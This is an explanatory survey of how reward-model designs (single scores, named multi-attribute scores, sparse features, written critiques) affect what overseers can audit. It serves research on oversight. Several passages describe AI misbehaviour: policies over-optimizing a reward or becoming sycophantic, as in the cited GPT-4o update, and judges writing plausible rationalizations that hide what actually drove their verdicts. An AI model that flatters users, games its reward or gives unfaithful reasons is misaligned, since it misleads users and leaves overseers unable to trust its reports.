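# How the design of a reward model affects what overseers can audit

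## What a reward model does and what an audit of one asks

A reward model scores or ranks a language model's answers so that training can push the language model towards answers with better scores. Developers rely on reward models where no program can check an answer. A unit test can show whether code works, but no comparable test can show whether a letter of apology strikes the right tone. For such tasks, developers collect human judgments, fit a reward model to them, and use it in place of the humans during training, when the language model produces far more answers than people could read. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, also describe using reward models to pick the best of several answers to a user's question and to filter machine-written text before it becomes training data.

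Researchers call the language model under training the *policy*. An *overseer* is a person or team, sometimes aided by software, who checks what a reward model rewards and why. Designs differ in how much output the overseer can examine. Some reward models output one number, while others output several named numbers, a written critique with a verdict, or grades against a list of criteria. An overseer can have more text to read without seeing any better what drives the scores, and this causes most of the difficulty in auditing reward models.

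### From comparisons to scores

The raw material is preference data. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one, and developers gather many thousands of such choices. To turn choices into scores they usually use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between the scores:

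P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.22), or about 0.82, so about 82 annotators in 100 should choose A. If the scores are equal, 50 in 100 should. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by adjusting the reward model to minimize the negative logarithm of each choice's probability. In this example, this penalty is 0.20 if the annotator chose A and 1.70 if the annotator chose B. In the second case, training moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

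The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both doesn't change its result. An overseer therefore can't interpret a score of 2.0 without seeing the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

A more serious limitation is that a label records which answer won but not why. Two answers to the same prompt may differ in accuracy, tone, length, layout and many smaller things at once. People use background knowledge to infer the reason for a choice. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. An observer would guess that the student wanted small classes and would not think of Brown's earlier place in the alphabet. The standard Bradley-Terry model includes no such background knowledge, so it treats all the differences it can represent as equally plausible causes of the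 choice.

### From scores to a policy

Once the reward model exists, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. They measure the drift as Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the quantity to maximize as the average reward minus 1/β times the divergence, where β stands for how hard the training pushes. The policy that does best on this objective has a simple form:

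new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × r)

The exponential turns a slight preference among annotators into a strong tendency in the trained policy. In an invented example, a prompt has only two possible answers, equally good, one long and one short, and the starting policy writes each half the time. Annotators choose the long one 62 times in 100, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts into a score gap of 0.5. With β at 1, the trained policy writes the long answer 62% of the time, matching the annotators. With β at 4 the share is 88%, and with β at 10 it is above 99%, even though annotators chose the short answer 38 times in 100.

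Selection without any training has a similar effect. If a developer draws four answers from the starting policy and keeps the highest-scoring one, the long answer wins 94% of the time. It would win just as often if the score gap were 0.01, because selection depends only on the order of the scores.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, in general, optimization makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour correlates with the exponential weight e^(β × r) among the starting policy's own answers. Optimization therefore amplifies a bias already in the reward rather than creating one. As β grows, a few rare answers with extremely high scores can outweigh all the ordinary ones. This complicates audits, because a reward model that gives flattery lower scores on average may still train a policy to flatter.

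Length is the usual example of an unnoticed preference, largely because *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, 2023) traced much of the increase in the length of trained models' answers to their reward models. But *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports that some newer reward models score long answers lower, so it is no longer safe to assume that a reward model favors longer answers.

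Researchers call it over-optimization when a policy's score keeps rising while its answers get worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines it as the regime in which a higher proxy reward (the reward model's score) strictly lowers the true reward (what people want). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats it as a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Typically, the answers improve at first and then get worse, while the score rises throughout.

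Lambert's *Lecture 9* distinguishes over-optimization from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorized its training examples and does badly on new ones, whereas an over-optimized policy scores better even on new prompts, and the problem is what the score measures. More preference data helps, but slowly. In the mathematical model of Aouad and colleagues, the divergence a developer can safely allow grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

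Such a preference can get past the usual checks, as it did in a well-known case at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that an added reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, had weakened the influence of its primary signal. According to Lambert, the offline benchmarks looked good and trial users preferred the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have blocked the release.

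### Four questions for an audit

An overseer may start by asking why a particular answer got its score. Comparing it with another answer rarely settles this, because two answers differ in so many ways. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a proposed explanation by rewriting the answers. If the explanation is that the winning answer gave a concrete example, the method adds an example to the losing answer, removes the one in the winning answer, changes as little else as possible, and scores both again. The explanation gains support if the losing answer's score rises and the winning answer's score falls.

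Explaining one score does not show what the model rewards in general. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) studies this by combining the effects of such rewrites over many comparisons. If making an answer more or less harmful always flips the preference, the reward model is very sensitive to harm, but if the preference flips only occasionally, something else usually determines it.

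Overseers also want to know whether they can find a bad preference before the policy trains on it, and one place to look is the preference data. *What's In My Human Feedback?* separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. This matters because a dataset whose paired answers are always about equally long can't show whether annotators prefer longer or shorter answers. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) also considers where a preference applies. A preference for refusing makes sense in a cluster of prompts about weapons but is a defect if it also applies to prompts about cooking.

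Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that an audit done before the policy is trained uses a fixed set of answers, whereas the trained policy will write different ones, drawn towards whatever the reward model scores highly. A reward model can therefore behave well on the audited answers and badly on the policy's.

The same difficulty complicates the last question, whether an overseer can correct a bad preference after finding it. Flaws tend to occur together, so removing the reward for length may push the policy toward a related flaw, such as an overconfident tone. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit's own answers can distinguish a real repair from such a substitution, even if the auditor knows the true reward. An overseer can distinguish them by testing answers from the newly trained policy while tracking the other flaws,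 so a correction calls for a second audit.

### Three ways for reasons to match a score

Whether written reasons explain why an answer got its score depends on what it means for reasons to "match" a score, and people use that word in at least three senses.

*Consistency* means that the score follows from the stated reasons. A reader who sees the prompt, the answers and the reasons, but not the verdict, should be able to work out the verdict. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) calls this "decision fidelity" and measures it with a classifier that predicts the decision from the input and the explanation. The paper also notes that an explanation can do well on this measure and still omit factors that went into the decision.

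*Soundness* means the reasons are true and are the ones a competent person would give. An auditor checks this by comparing the reasons with the facts and with expert practice, without examining how the reward model works.

*Causal faithfulness* means that the stated reasons produced the score. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and calls it dangerous to confuse the two. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) observes that a model can reach the correct conclusion in one way while its explanation describes another, so a correct conclusion doesn't show that the explanation is faithful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) draws a similar distinction for human action between normative reasons, which favour an action, and motivating reasons, which are the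 reasons someone acts on.

An invented pair of answers shows how the senses come apart. A user writes that a recipe for four people needs 300 grams of flour and asks how much to use for six. Answer A gives 450 grams, which is right, and explains the scaling at length. Answer B says "400 grams" and stops. The reward model here is a generative judge, a language model that writes a critique and then gives a verdict. Suppose that length alone decides its verdicts, so that when an experimenter trims A to two words and pads B with filler, the verdict switches from A to B. The judge might write any of these critiques:

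| Pair | Critique and verdict | Consistent | Sound | Causally faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A has the right amount and B does not, so A is better | yes | yes | no |
| Original | A is longer, so A is better | yes | no | yes |
| A trimmed, B padded | A has the right amount and B does not, so B is better | no | yes | no |
| A trimmed, B padded | B has the right amount and A does not, so B is better | yes | no | no |

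The critique in the top row is a rationalization, a plausible account whose reasons did not produce the verdict. It is the hardest to catch because an overseer who checks its arithmetic and logic will find no errors. Usually only the verdict reaches the policy, so a policy that trains on this judge learns to write at length, regardless of any reasons about flour in the critiques. The critique in the second row looks foolish but is much more useful, because the overseer can see from it what is wrong.

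However, an unsound critique does not prove that the judge relied on the bad reason it gave. In an example from *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a user has frozen during a presentation, and a judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply to the clinical one but credits the sympathetic reply's bulleted list. *R-Align* interprets this as the judge relying on the formatting, but the judge may instead have responded to the sympathy and explained its choice badly. Telling which would take an experiment, such as removing the bullets and asking the judge again.

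### Which evidence can test which sense

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions.

Experiments test causal faithfulness most directly. Researchers can add a *cue*, which is information irrelevant to quality, such as a label naming a famous author, and check whether the verdict changes without the critique mentioning the label. They can also remove the critique and check whether the verdict changes. A judge that ignores one cue may still be influenced by others.

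Statistical tests across many verdicts can test for consistency, meaning whether overall scores follow from the grades on separate criteria. A close fit does not show that the grades caused the scores, because a judge could reach its verdict first and then produce grades to match. Comparing a judge's reasons with reference reasons written by experts or a stronger model tests only whether the judge's reasons are sound.

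Other researchers look inside the network. With a *probe*, a small classifier that reads information from a model's internal activations, they can show that the model represents the length of an answer. To show that length affects the score, they have to alter the activations and see whether the score changes.

Studies of training track how reasons and scores change as a judge or a policy learns. They can provide evidence about any of the three senses, depending on what the researchers measure. Studies of human auditors and reports from developers test whether people who can see the reasons answer the four audit questions correctly.

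## Designs that output numbers: single scores and several named scores

The simplest reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Researchers call it a scalar-head reward model, after the small last layer, or *scalar head*, that turns the network's internal state into that number. Developers usually build one from an ordinary language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a scalar head. A multi-objective reward model has several such heads, each named after a quality such as helpfulness or correctness, and combines their outputs into one score. An overseer can see from the names what each head is meant to measure, but the output of the "correctness" head may not depend on whether the answer is correct.

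### From an answer to one number

The network takes the prompt and the answer as a single text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). It represents each token as a long list of numbers and updates these lists layer by layer. The list for the last token, after the last layer, is the internal state h from which the score comes. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, writes the final step as

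r = w · h + b

where w is a list of learned weights as long as h, and b is a constant. The head multiplies each entry of h by the matching weight and adds up the products. If h had only three entries, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the weights were 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2, the products would be 0.8, −0.3 and −0.1, and the score would be 0.4 plus the constant. The constant is the same for every answer, so it drops out of any comparison.

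Real models have far more entries. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an openly released reward model that Nadaf studies, has 4,096. An overseer who has the model's parameters can list all 4,096 products and check that they add up to the score. But the entries are unnamed, and the computation that separates right answers from wrong ones happens in the layers before the head.

An overseer without access to the reward model's parameters can still score any text, rank answers, and edit an answer to see how its score changes. With or without that access, the overseer gets no stated reason for a score, and so has nothing to check for consistency, soundness or faithfulness until they propose a reason and test it.

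### Testing a proposed reason with edited answers

An overseer can test a reason for a score by rewriting answers, as *RewardExplainer* does. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses rewriting to estimate how much an attribute such as length changes the score on average. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers would also include the effects of other differences between them, such as accuracy.

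Changing exactly one attribute of a text is rarely possible. When Reber and colleagues have GPT-4o rewrite a text to change one attribute, it also tends to fix typos and tidy the formatting. They therefore have GPT-4o rewrite the result to restore the original attribute, then compare the two rewrites, since both have been tidied.

In one test, researchers added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured how much the opening vowel affected a reward model's score. The true effect should be close to zero. One misspelt review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that the vowel lowered the score by 2.0. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to restore the vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an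 effect of zero.

For leading reward models, the method gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than simple averages did, and Reber and colleagues suggest that apparent length bias may be mostly an artefact of careless measurement. They also compared one reward model with a newer one whose developers had tried to correct biases, including length bias. The improvement was smaller than the simple averages implied, and the newer model may have started to penalize complexity.

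The double rewrite costs only about $60 for 25,000 reviews, but it has limits. The proof that it works assumes that GPT-4o makes the same incidental changes in both directions, and that those changes affect the score independently of the attribute under test. Making a helpful answer unhelpful can also move the score by a different amount than making an unhelpful answer helpful, so an overseer has to decide which effect matters. The method also tests only attributes that someone has thought to name.

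### ArmoRM: nineteen named scores and a gate

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model), a four-part model that scores named qualities, such as helpfulness, separately. The paper gives a hypothetical example of a high score that comes 40% from helpfulness and 60% from length. An overseer who saw that split could reset the weights so that the whole score came from helpfulness.

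| Part | What it does | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | Turns the prompt and answer into an internal state | Preference pairs, used earlier to train an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on Llama-3 8B |
| 19 attribute heads | Output one named score each | Ratings from eight datasets |
| Verbosity correction | Subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from the attribute scores | None; the multiples come from correlations in one dataset |
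| Gate | Sets a weight for each attribute, given the prompt | Preference pairs from ten datasets |

Each of the 19 attribute heads is a scalar head with its own list of weights, and all share one internal state. Training adjusts only the heads, to minimize the squared difference between each head's output and the corresponding rating, which is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In HelpSteer (about 35,000 examples), 200 annotators in the United States rated helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In UltraFeedback (about 240,000 examples), GPT-4 rated instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave an overall score. Five more heads concern code and one concerns safety. Because both HelpSteer and UltraFeedback rate helpfulness, ArmoRM has two helpfulness heads, which the developers kept separate because the judges had followed different instructions.

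The correction exists because Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most of the attribute scores were highly correlated with verbosity. The gate can't offset this, because its weights are never negative. They therefore replace each attribute score with

corrected score = attribute score − λ × verbosity score

and choose λ separately for each attribute, so that the corrected score has no rank correlation with the verbosity score across UltraFeedback. If the helpfulness head outputs 0.8, the verbosity head outputs 0.6 and λ is 0.5, then 0.5 enters the final sum. The verbosity score is itself a prediction of how verbose human raters would find the answer, rather than a word count. The correction also holds only on average over that one dataset, so verbosity may still raise scores on other kinds of prompt.

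The gate is a small network with three hidden layers. It takes the internal state at the end of the prompt, before any of the answer, and outputs 19 weights that add up to 1. ArmoRM multiplies each corrected score by its weight and adds the results to get the final score. The developers trained the gate on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry method, holding everything else fixed. They had no labels for which qualities should matter for a given prompt.

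ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. The Bradley-Terry model that supplied ArmoRM's backbone scored 83.6. The paper reports no test of whether each of the 19 scores measures the quality it is named after.

### Reading a weighted sum

An invented example with three attributes, leaving out the verbosity correction, shows what the design lets an overseer inspect. Answer 1 scores 0.8 on helpfulness, 0.3 on correctness and 0.9 on detail. Answer 2 scores 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3. If the gate sets the weights at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the totals are

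Answer 1: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.73

Answer 2: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.57

and Answer 1 wins. A differently trained gate might set the weights at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The attribute scores stay the same, but the totals become 0.51 and 0.75, and Answer 2 wins. Multiplying each weight by the gap between the two answers gives each attribute's contribution to the result:

| Attribute | Answer 1 minus Answer 2 | Weight | Contribution | Other weight | Other contribution |
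|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +0.2 | 0.5 | +0.10 | 0.3 | +0.06 |
| Correctness | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.12 | 0.6 | −0.36 |
| Detail | +0.6 | 0.3 | +0.18 | 0.1 | +0.06 |
| Total | | | +0.16 | | −0.24 |

When correctness has a weight of 0.2, Answer 1 wins by 0.16. Detail adds 0.18 to that margin, so Answer 1 would lose without it. Helpfulness has the largest weight but does not decide the result, because the two answers are almost equally helpful. When correctness has a weight of 0.6, it outweighs the other two attributes together, and Answer 2 wins. If helpfulness and detail keep their original 5:3 ratio, the winner changes once the weight on correctness passes about 0.37.

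An overseer could see that correctness has a weight of 0.2 and object that this is far too little when the prompt asks about drug doses. With a scalar head, the overseer would see only the scores 0.73 and 0.57.

The breakdown can also expose a weakness in the gate's design. The weights depend only on the prompt, so they don't change when the answer contains something unexpected. Suppose the gate gives safety a weight of 0.02 on a cooking question. If dangerous advice in an answer drops its safety score from 1 to 0, that drop lowers the total by only 0.02, and slightly better scores elsewhere could make up for it.

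### How much the names tell an overseer

The arithmetic guarantees that the named scores produce the final score. Few explanations of a neural network come with such a guarantee, but it covers only the last step. The correctness score is itself the output of a scalar head, computed from 4,096 unnamed products just like the single score of an ordinary reward model. Four of ArmoRM's 19 heads have labels such as "overall score" and "overall quality" that don't name a specific quality, so an overseer who sees a large contribution from one of them learns only that the answer seemed good.

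A head learns to predict ratings from any features that predict them in the training data. If raters tended to mark confident answers as correct, a head named "correctness" could achieve a low training error by responding to confidence. A direct test would be to insert a factual error into an answer, change nothing else, and see whether the correctness score falls further than the others. Nobody seems to have published such a test for ArmoRM's 19 heads.

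The closest evidence is on how much the qualities overlap. Nadaf computed directions in ArmoRM's internal state for four qualities and compared them by cosine, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The values ranged from 0.34 to 0.95, versus 0.53 to 0.92 in Skywork's single-score model. ArmoRM therefore separates some qualities better than an ordinary reward model does, but at least one pair of its directions is nearly identical. The comparison covers only four directions, not all 19 heads, and an overlap doesn't show which of the two qualities is mislabeled.

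Overlap between scores can also come from the human ratings rather than the model. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports that people's ratings of AI models on seven attributes are strongly correlated and share a component, which it calls common perceived quality. The ratings also contain information specific to each attribute. People who said they valued an attribute gave relatively higher ratings to models that other people had found strong on it. The coefficient for this link was 0.93, but it fell to 0.29 when the researchers removed the common component and to about zero when they paired each attribute with the ratings for a different one. The link was also close to zero when they measured the attributes with automatic proxies computed from the text, so two measures with the same name can behave quite differently.

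Machine labels, including the many that GPT-4 produced for ArmoRM, may have a similar problem. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) finds some spillover between traits when language models grade essays.

When the heads' scores overlap, the breakdown of the total by attribute becomes arbitrary. If the helpfulness and correctness heads always gave the same score, weighting them 0.5 and 0.2 would produce the same total as weighting them 0.2 and 0.5. An overseer would read the first total as mostly helpfulness and the second as mostly correctness, even though the model rewards the same responses in both cases. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), which puts attribute heads and an overall-preference head on one backbone, assumes in its theory that the two kinds of score are positively correlated.

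Strong overlap can be avoided, though. In *Boosting Virtual Agent Learning and Reasoning* (2025), a reward model scores each step of a software agent's work on five dimensions, and every correlation between them is below 0.47. The paper treats the dimensions as independent, which overstates the result, since at a correlation of 0.47 one score still accounts for about a fifth of the variation in another.

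### What the gate's weights explain

An overseer can read a gate's weights exactly and still learn almost nothing from them. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) examines reward models with a gate and several scoring heads, called experts, that have no names in advance and learn only from preference pairs. With conventional training, the gate gave the experts nearly equal weight on every prompt, with an evenness of 0.996, where 1 means exactly equal. The experts also behaved much alike. Adding training terms that reward concentrated weights and dissimilar experts reduced the evenness to 0.157 but lowered accuracy by two to three percentage points.

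They also tried to steer ArmoRM by retraining its gate. The test used pairs of answers in which the better answer depends on the quality being judged, such as humour or scientific rigour. With 50 examples for each quality, ArmoRM's accuracy rose 0.63 points to 42.9%. Their own design gained 25.8 points and reached 72.1%.

If ArmoRM's heads are too similar for new weights to matter, moving weight from length to helpfulness, the repair its developers had in mind, may achieve little. However, ArmoRM's accuracy did not change at all on five of the seven qualities, which might only mean that the retraining barely affected its gate. The comparison also comes from the developers of a rival design.

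The first paper described each expert by the prompts on which the gate gave it the most weight. The same group's next paper, *Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026), points out that this shows which prompts an expert handles but not which answers it prefers. The group therefore selects pairs of answers by the expert's contribution (the weight times the score gap, as in the table above) and has a language model describe what those pairs have in common.

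Some of the resulting descriptions are what an overseer would want. One expert favoured broad, tangential exposition over direct answers, and another favoured lengthy chat over concision. But three of the 20 experts in that model received the same description word for word. Removing an expert also changed the verdict on only about 1% of its most characteristic pairs, and on 7% in a second dataset taken from Reddit.

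### Scores built from sparse, labelled features

ArmoRM's developers have to choose the attributes beforehand and get ratings for each one. In newer designs, researchers try to discover the named parts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to represent a model's internal state as a combination of a few active features from a very large set. They hope that each feature will correspond to one recognizable idea.

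Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a model called SARM in this way. They first trained an autoencoder on internal states from the middle layer of a Llama-3 model reading general web text. They then discarded the layers above the middle, attached the autoencoder's encoder, and put a scalar head on top of the features:

r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M

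Here z is how active a feature is and w is its weight in the score. In the version built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, M is about 65,000, but no more than 192 features are active for any answer. Zhang and colleagues trained the head and the remaining layers on ordinary preference pairs and kept the encoder fixed. They then ran the model on a separate dataset, collected the texts that activated each feature, and had GPT-4o describe what those texts had in common.

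The result is a sum like ArmoRM's, but longer and more detailed. For example, a feature labelled as calculations and programming has a positive weight, and one labelled as harmful actions and advice has a negative weight. In a single steering test, changing the weight of a safety-related feature shifted the scores of safe answers to safety prompts and had little effect on the other scores.

SARM's score, like ArmoRM's, is an exact sum of labeled parts, but the labels may not describe what the parts measure. One positively weighted feature is labeled "Ethical considerations". The texts that activate it include a warning never to ask for sensitive information by email, which fits the label, and "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask," which doesn't. An overseer who trusted the label would think the model was rewarding ethics when it might be rewarding a polite sign-off.

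The layers below the encoder keep changing as the model learns from preference pairs, and nothing in the objective ties a feature to one meaning. So those layers could learn to activate a positively weighted feature for any property that annotators liked. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the features are not guaranteed to match the concepts people want.

Description fidelity measures how well a feature's description matches the feature's activity on new examples. A language model judges whether each example fits the description, and researchers correlate those judgments with how active the feature was. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, SARM's descriptions scored 0.09, compared with 0.01 for random descriptions and 0.38 for the group's own design. *Beyond Routing Weights* gives SARM 0.06 on one dataset and 0.16 on another, compared with 0.36 and 0.42 for the group's newer method.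 The group has an interest in the outcome, and a language model did the judging. But SARM's scores are low in absolute terms, and even the best of these descriptions fit new examples only loosely.

Reports also differ on whether SARM's transparency reduces its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report that SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, beating ArmoRM (66.5) and several much larger models. When Wang, Mu and colleagues trained SARM on a different preference dataset, it chose the better answer 75.7% of the time, compared with 83.5% for a model with a single scalar head.

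A developer can also add an autoencoder to a finished reward model, but the autoencoder reproduces the model's internal state only approximately, so the breakdown misses part of the score. *IR³* (2026), which calls its breakdown a reward scorecard, trains the autoencoder to keep the reproduction error especially small along the direction that the scalar head uses. SARM's breakdown covers the whole score, because the score depends only on the features.

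*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also starts from sparse features. It uses an existing autoencoder to find the features whose activity differs most between preferred and rejected answers, 128 for each side. Each feature has a direction in the model's internal state, and SparseRM measures how far an answer's state points along each of the 256 directions. A small neural network then turns these measurements into a score, so the score is no longer an exact sum over features. SparseRM trains less than 1% as many parameters as conventional reward models do, and about a thousand labelled examples were enough to train it.

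The small network at the end of SparseRM can combine the measurements in non-additive ways, so an overseer cannot read off how much each direction contributed, as they could with ArmoRM or SARM. The measurements also differ from the feature activities, because a state can point partly along a direction even when the corresponding feature is inactive. A description based on the texts that activate the feature may therefore not fit what SparseRM measures.

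When Liu, Li and colleagues used the feature activities themselves as input, accuracy fell by about two points on each of three datasets. They also compared the selected directions with random ones. Accuracy was 94.4%, 90.2% and 93.6% with the selected directions, and 93.0%, 88.0% and 90.7% with the random ones. Because random directions do nearly as well, SparseRM's accuracy is weak evidence that the selected directions represent anything a person would recognize.

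## Designs that output critiques or graded criteria

An ArmoRM score comes with named parts, but an overseer who wants to know why the correctness part is low has to guess. A generative judge writes its reasons in ordinary language. If it writes in its critique that an answer gives the wrong dose, the overseer can look up the dose. Telling whether the wrong dose affected the score is harder, and how hard it is depends partly on how the design gets from critique to score.

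In a thought experiment that distinguishes the designs, an overseer replaces the critique with one that argues the opposite, leaves the prompt and answers unchanged, and has the system produce the score again.

| Design | Input to the scoring step | Score after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict first, explanation after | Prompt and answers | Always the same |
| Critique first, then a verdict by the same model | Prompt, answers and critique | May stay the same |
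| Critique first, then a scalar head | Prompt, answer and critique | May stay the same |
| Notes first, then a verdict from the notes alone | Notes | Changes, unless the new notes lead to the same result |

### Explanations written after the verdict

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends only on the text before it. When a judge writes "B is better" and then explains why, it picks B before writing any of the explanation, so an overseer could replace the explanation with unrelated text without changing the verdict.

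Such an explanation can still be true, because the computation that led the model to B may also shape what it writes next. But the model is now continuing a text that contains the verdict, so it is likely to argue for B whatever led it to that verdict.

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a related problem with a judge they built, DeepSeek-GRM. For some training examples, they told the judge which answer was best before it wrote its critique and scores. The judge sometimes took shortcuts in these critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. Leaving the hinted examples out of training lowered the judge's average accuracy by 0.8 points, while leaving out the unhinted ones lowered it by 1.4. The researchers tentatively attribute this difference to the shortcuts. This is only indirect evidence about explanations written after the fact,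 because the judge was given the best answer instead of reaching its own verdict first.

### Critiques written before the verdict

When the critique comes first, it can influence the verdict, because the model generates the verdict from text that includes the critique. But that text also includes the answers, so the model can reach a verdict without relying on the critique. In the flour example, a judge could write a page about grams per person and still pick the longer answer.

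A critique probably matters more when the judge can't reach a verdict in one pass. For example, a judge checking a long calculation can write down intermediate results and use them later. The critique probably matters less when comparing two jokes, because the judge may already favor one before writing it.

DeepSeek-GRM adds a step before the critique, in which it reads a prompt and one or more answers and writes its own principles for judging them. It then critiques the answers using those principles and gives each one a whole-number score from 1 to 10, which a program extracts from the text. In the main phase of training, the model received a reward of +1 when it gave the best answer the highest score and −1 when it did not. This training was outcome-only, because the reward did not depend on the principles or the critique.

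The principles seem to affect the verdicts. Without them, average accuracy fell from 69.9% to 67.5%. In an earlier experiment, Liu, Wang and colleagues gave principles to Gemma-2-27B, the model they later turned into DeepSeek-GRM. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, it scored 59.1% with no principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with GPT-4o's principles, filtered to keep those that had already led to correct scores. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own unfiltered principles. If GPT-4o saw the answers when it wrote the principles, the filtered ones may have helped partly by hinting at which answer was better.

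DeepSeek-GRM writes its principles with the answers already in its input, which should worry an overseer. A judge that already favors the longer answer can choose thoroughness as a principle. The bias will then be hidden in that choice, because the critique will apply the principle correctly and the score will follow from the critique.

The most accurate version is also the hardest to audit. Liu, Wang and colleagues drew 32 judgments for each prompt, each with its own principles, and added up the scores, which raised accuracy to 71.0%. They then trained a scalar-head reward model to rate the judgments and kept only the higher-rated half, which raised accuracy to 72.8%. An overseer of that system has 32 critiques to read for each prompt, possibly based on conflicting principles, and no stated reasons for which ones were kept.

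Other developers use reinforcement learning to train judges to reason at greater length, rewarding reasoning that ends in the right verdict. Chen, Li and colleagues built RM-R1 this way in 2025, and Whitehouse and colleagues built J1 the same year. RM-R1 first writes criteria for chat prompts and works out its own solution to reasoning problems. An overseer can check that solution line by line, although the judge may still prefer an answer for some other reason. J1's training also rewards the judge for reaching the same verdict when the two answers swap places. This discourages a known bias toward whichever answer comes first or second, but it doesn't ensure that the verdict depends on the written reasoning.

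Longer reasoning does not always make a better judge. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained for long reasoning, did worse on a sample of 300 comparisons than a 236-billion-parameter judge that had completed only the first phase of their training.

Written reasoning also takes time to generate. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) timed several judges on 100 prompts. Two 7-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1 took 171 and 260 seconds, and two 14-billion-parameter versions took 323 and 382 seconds. JudgeLRM, another 7-billion-parameter judge, took 26 seconds. Some 2026 designs save this time by compressing the reasoning into vectors that no one can read, so the overseer has roughly as much to audit as with a scalar-head model.

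Whether writing critiques improves a reward model's performance depends on the task. In their survey of reward models for reasoning, Liu and colleagues conclude that judges that write critiques typically beat number-only models built on the same base, at least in some reasoning scenarios. Liu, Wang and colleagues found the reverse on one benchmark of answers that can be checked for correctness, where their number-only model scored 66.7% and DeepSeek-GRM, which writes critiques, scored 59.8%. DeepSeek-GRM did better on average across all their benchmarks, but only by 1.3 points before voting.

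### Critiques that feed a scalar head

Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, combined a critique with the scalar head of an ordinary reward model. Their design, CLoud, writes a critique of one answer, and the head then computes a score from the model's internal state after the prompt, the answer and the critique. They trained it in four steps:

1. A large model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, wrote a critique of every answer in the preference data, standing in for human critics.
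2. A smaller Llama-3 model learned to write critiques like these.
3. The smaller model wrote new critiques of all the answers, which replaced the originals.
4. The researchers added a scalar head and trained it on the preference pairs by the Bradley-Terry method, with the new critiques in the input. The model kept practising critique writing at the same time.

In the paper's illustration, a user asks how to improve reward models, and the answer suggests better preference data and better preference models. The critique is positive about both suggestions but faults the answer for leaving out generating critiques out loud, and the reward head outputs a score of 0.379. An overseer can judge whether that criticism is fair but can't work out from the critique why the score is 0.379 rather than 0.2 or 0.6, because the network converts the text to a number internally.

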